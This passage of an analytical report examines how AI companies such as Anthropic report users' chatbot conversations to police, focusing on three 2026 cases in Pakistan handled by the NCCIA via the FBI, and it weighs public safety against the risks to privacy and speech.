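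A ban by one company doesn't apply to the others, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the users it banned increasingly seemed to use several models at once. The companies do share some information. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda account after a tip from OpenAI. But this cooperation covers only the providers that take part, and it can't stop police from using a model they have already downloaded.

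The effect would also vary among the five countries. Turkey's police cybercrime department already builds its own AI tools, so it could probably replace a hosted model within weeks. Pakistan's much smaller NCCIA would find it harder to maintain servers and software and would probably turn to a contractor.

Public disclosure may be more useful than banning the account. Anthropic's report revealed that a Chinese state security bureau had written its own manual for using AI in surveillance, which the bureau had no reason to publish. If a provider found an account run by Egyptian or Pakistani police, a few published paragraphs could answer questions that tenders, parliamentary transcripts and police statements have left open. But OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to publish, and naming a police force in a country where they sell their products would hurt them more than naming one in China, where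 neither offers its service. The access to conversations that makes such disclosures possible also lets a company report its users to the police.

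## Chatbot conversations reported to Pakistan's cybercrime police

Between September and November 2026, Pakistan's cybercrime agency, the NCCIA, acted against three 17-year-olds over their conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic had flagged the conversations, and the NCCIA reportedly learned of them through the FBI. Investigators suspect the boys of an attempted poisoning, a planned murder and a planned bombing, so none of the cases concerns political or religious speech. But the NCCIA also arrests journalists over their posts, and these reports give it private messages and identifying details that it didn't have to ask for.

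### What the police allege and what they found

| City | What the police allege | What they found | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi | He told Claude of a plan to kill a police officer's son | Nothing that supports a charge | No prosecution, but police keep him under watch |
| Bahawalpur | He put methanol in his father's food, then asked Claude why it had no effect | Methanol and other chemicals at his home | Bail, after his father forgave him |
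| Lahore | He asked Claude how to make an explosive device and spoke of attacking a college | No chemicals, weapons or explosives | Police case under PECA and the Penal Code |

The Karachi case became public through Geo News' *Chatbot that called FBI* (2026). Between 1 and 4 September, the boy wrote to Claude that the officer had insulted his father, that he couldn't stop thinking about it and that he had an "executable plan". He compared himself to the hero of the television series *Dexter*, a serial killer who works in forensics. When the NCCIA traced him, he said he had been writing a story. His father, who turned out to be a head constable, said the boy spent most of his time at home watching drama series. The messages could have been a real plan or a story, since a teenager who makes up a crime story may well borrow from his own family. The agency has no case to bring but is still watching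 him, and it isn't clear how or for how long. Turkey's police cybercrime chief described a similar practice with posts that prosecutors had cleared.

The police have more evidence in the Bahawalpur case. The First Information Report, the document that opens a criminal case in Pakistan, lists methanol and four other chemicals from the boy's home as possible ingredients of poison, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance*. But the NCCIA's director, Hassam Bin Iqbal, said the boy had wanted to make biodiesel, for which methanol and two of the other chemicals are ordinary ingredients. The chemicals alone prove little, so the accusation rests mainly on the conversation. According to Geo News, the boy told Claude on 12 September that his father had swallowed methanol "accidentally" and asked why nothing had happened.

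In the NCCIA's first statement, quoted in Geo News' *Teenage arrested in Bahawalpur over AI-assisted attempt to poison father* (2026), a spokesperson said that the student had used an AI tool to look for a way to make and administer poison, and credited "intelligence from abroad". But in the later, fuller account, he went to Claude after the alleged attempt, and Claude refused to go on helping. The boy denies planning anything, and his father has supported him throughout. Pakistani law lets the victims of many violent crimes forgive the offender, which probably helped him get bail but doesn't settle whether he tried to poison anyone.

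The evidence looks weakest in Lahore, where the police have taken the most action without finding anything at the suspect's home. IANS's *17-year-old arrested in Lahore after Claude AI chat reveals blast plans* (2026), which relays another outlet's report, describes a first-year college student who allegedly mentioned the attack in passing, even while chatting about coffee. Officers took his devices and are checking whom he was in touch with, and psychologists are examining him. IANS doesn't name the sections of PECA that the police used. The Act's speech offences cover glorifying, spreading or publishing something, and a private question to a chatbot fits none of them well. The police may have cited PECA partly because the NCCIA's powers come from it.

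Anthropic doesn't seem to have commented publicly on any of the three cases. Nearly everything public about the conversations comes from the NCCIA or from reporters its officials briefed, and those officials chose the excerpts. In the Karachi and Lahore cases, the full text might show whether the boy was joking, making things up or planning. The full text matters less in Bahawalpur, where the police have objects to examine.

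### When Anthropic reports a user

The best example of how such a report comes about is American. In early October, Florida police arrested a woman who had allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Automated monitoring flagged her messages, staff read them and Anthropic contacted the police, according to an arrest report described in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, also describes an August case in which a user said he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police, and a spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended".

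Anthropic's privacy policy gives it wide discretion to share personal data with authorities. Under the text in force since 8 July 2026, which ConductAtlas shows beside the earlier version, Anthropic may do so if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for one of several purposes, including preventing serious harm to people or property and dealing with fraud "or other illegal activity". Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change, which applies only to consumer accounts, as added clarity. That is fair for threats of harm, because the January text already allowed disclosure to protect anyone's health or safety, but that text had no express ground for illegal activity in general. The new clause doesn't specify which country's law determines what is illegal, and in Pakistan a false post that is likely to cause unrest is a crime.

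Anthropic applies stricter rules when a government requests a user's chats, such as a dissident's, than when the company volunteers them. It requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless it believes that quick disclosure might prevent imminent physical harm or death in an emergency. It may reject requests that are too broad or vague, and it normally tells the user about the request.

These published rules don't distinguish between police forces. The July clause refers to "government authorities, law enforcement, or other third parties" without further conditions. Anthropic asks officers to state their country, but its instructions for police don't specify whether the answer affects the outcome. The company may have internal rules on this. Its ban on using Claude to profile dissidents applies to customers, and the NCCIA can receive a report without being a customer.

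It is also possible that Anthropic never chose to involve the NCCIA. The First Information Report in the Bahawalpur case records that Pakistan's Foreign Ministry passed on the FBI's information on 22 September, so at least two government bodies handled it before it reached the agency. American law may help to explain this route. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider voluntarily disclose the content of messages to a government body in an emergency, but its definition covers only American bodies. Courts have not settled how far the Act applies to chatbots. If Anthropic reports only to the FBI, American officials decide whether a foreign police force gets the tip. IANS reports that Anthropic also informed Pakistan in the Lahore case. That may be loose wording, but if it is accurate, the company dealt directly with the NCCIA.

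OpenAI announced a narrower test in August 2025, saying it might refer users to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That test doesn't depend on the receiving agency's record either.

The companies' published figures don't show how often this happens. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and sent 15,079 child safety reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. The page gives no count of users Anthropic reported to police for other reasons, and no breakdown by country. About one in ten appeals against bans succeeded (42,000 of 398,000). People who appeal are more likely to have a good case, so the error rate for all bans is probably lower. Banned users can appeal, but the boys in Pakistan apparently learned of the reports when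 the police came.

Brinsa accepts that Anthropic had reason to act on the two American threats, but objects that the company publishes neither its threshold for a report nor its procedure for making one. *Between 988 and 911*, a policy report named after the American crisis and emergency numbers, proposes requiring providers to disclose and follow a policy on violent threats and to have people review each case before referring it. Providers would refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities, and would have no general duty to monitor users. Some people in crisis could be directed to the 988 helpline instead of the police, whereas in Lahore psychologists became involved alongside the police after the arrest.

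### How Pakistani police normally get user data

In May 2026 the PTA told a Senate committee that it doesn't obtain user data for criminal investigations. According to ProPakistani's *PTA Says It Does Not Access Social Media Data for Criminal Investigation*, it said this is the NCCIA's job and that the NCCIA deals directly with platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Even with the court warrant that PECA generally requires, the NCCIA depends on a foreign company's willingness to comply, because a Pakistani warrant has little force against a company with no staff or property in the country.

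The PTA complained to the same committee that the large platforms cooperated poorly. It had asked them to register under Pakistan's social media rules of 2021, but none had opened an office there. The companies cited unclear regulation and business reasons, and also feared that their employees could face criminal liability. That fear is reasonable, because police could arrest a local manager to press the company for users' names. The lack of local offices hinders investigations of fraud and harassment, but it also protects people who criticise the government.

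The resistance may be easing. Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Rights Tracker* (2026) records in an entry of 23 July that the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) has set up a direct channel with Meta to speed up cybercrime investigations. The NCCIA took over the FIA's cybercrime wing in 2025, so the entry may refer to the new agency by its old name, or the FIA may want the channel for its remaining work. The channel could simply carry the same requests faster, with Meta still checking each one. Its speed would matter far less than whether it covers PECA's speech offences.

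When an AI company starts the process by reporting a conversation, the NCCIA gets identifying details before it has persuaded a judge, rather than after. In the Bahawalpur case, the FBI supplied several IP addresses and the email address linked to the account. The agency matched them with the national identity database and had announced an arrest by the day after the Foreign Ministry's message.

### The case for reporting

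The main argument for reporting comes from a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI staff had flagged the attacker's use of ChatGPT for possible links to violence, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which summarises a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Months later the attacker killed eight people and injured 27, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. OpenAI's chief executive apologised to the town in April 2026. A report could have given the police a chance to act, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

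Chat records can hold warning signs well before an attack. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Attacks on schools are also a serious danger in Pakistan, where the South Asia Terrorism Portal counted 11 attacks on educational institutions in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in 2026 up to mid-June, with 13 deaths. A police officer in Lahore would find it hard to justify ignoring a message about bombing a college.

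Refusing to help is not enough either, because the user can go elsewhere. When Claude stopped answering the Bahawalpur boy, he replied that he had Grok, and he reportedly then consulted both Grok and ChatGPT. Geo News reports that only Anthropic alerted the FBI. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, eight of ten chatbots regularly helped users plan violent attacks, while Claude was one of two that typically refused. A determined person will therefore usually find a chatbot that helps, but a report can allow police to reach them whichever chatbot they use next.

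An emergency report needs to arrive quickly. Ten days passed between the boy's message about the methanol and the Foreign Ministry's letter to the NCCIA. If the accusation is true, his father went on eating at home during that time. It isn't clear why it took so long. The report could still be useful after ten days, but the delay weakens the claim that there was no time to ask a judge.

Tumbler Ridge also shows why it is difficult to set a reporting threshold. An attack still months away is hard to describe as imminent, so a strict test might have excluded the case that supporters of reporting cite most. A looser test would catch more real plans, but also many more people who are angry, joking or writing fiction.

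### The agency that receives the tip

The strongest objection to reporting is that the NCCIA also handles speech cases, and its officers can use what they learn from a tip about a murder plot in those cases. Once a user's email address, IP addresses and home address are in a Pakistani police file, Anthropic has no practical way to get them back or check who reads them. The FBI could attach conditions to a tip, but there is no public sign that it did.

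The police search that follows a report may expose more than the chat did. Police seized the Bahawalpur boy's phone, and in Lahore they are examining the suspect's online activity and contacts. A phone can hold years of private messages, and in Pakistan some of these could support a blasphemy charge. An officer looking for a bomb plot might find a joke about religion or a friend's criticism of the army. Nothing suggests this happened in any of the three cases, but a company that considers only the danger described in the chat will miss this risk.

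False alarms also have worse consequences in some countries than in others. In November a man in Namyangju, South Korea, lost his temper with Claude and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. The company told the FBI, which told the Korean police. 김 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* that officers came to his home eight days later with a special unit on standby, found no explosives, accepted that he had been venting and closed the matter on the spot. In Lahore, a search that also found nothing led to a criminal case. The two cases aren't equivalent, because the Lahore messages were probably more detailed, but Anthropic can't determine how the police will treat a user they find harmless.

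Anthropic could set a higher reporting threshold for countries whose cybercrime police also prosecute critics, and send only the threat and the details needed to find the person. This would be better than withholding every report from Pakistan, which would leave potential victims there with less protection than those in Florida. The higher threshold and the limits on content would work only if the FBI cooperated, because it may already hold the conversation when someone decides where to send it. Anthropic could also publish the number of reports by country.

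### Threats and speech

All the reports described here, in Pakistan, the United States and South Korea, involved an alleged plan or threat to hurt people or bomb a building. No publicly reported case concerns criticism, insult, false information or blasphemy. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic routinely reports opinions, but isolated cases are still possible, because the company publishes no count of its reports and the police choose which arrests to announce. The July clause on illegal activity would also permit such a report if the company judged illegality by local law.

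Several reports, however, were based only on words. The men in San Francisco and Namyangju said they had been joking, the woman in Florida said she used Claude as a diary, and the Karachi boy said he was writing a story. Each had a motive to say so, but police in Karachi and Namyangju found nothing to contradict the explanations given there. According to 林 and 杨 (2026), in *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查*, South Korean police were still considering whether a threat made only to a chatbot is punishable, since nobody had posted it publicly.

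A Pakistani court may have to answer a similar question in the Lahore case. If it holds that a message to a chatbot counts as spreading or transmitting information under PECA, the ruling could apply to much more than bomb threats. For example, someone who asked Claude to draft a post about a minister could face a speech charge over text no one else had read. Prosecutors have not publicly brought such a charge so far. A judge could also reject the PECA charge and still let the Penal Code case continue.
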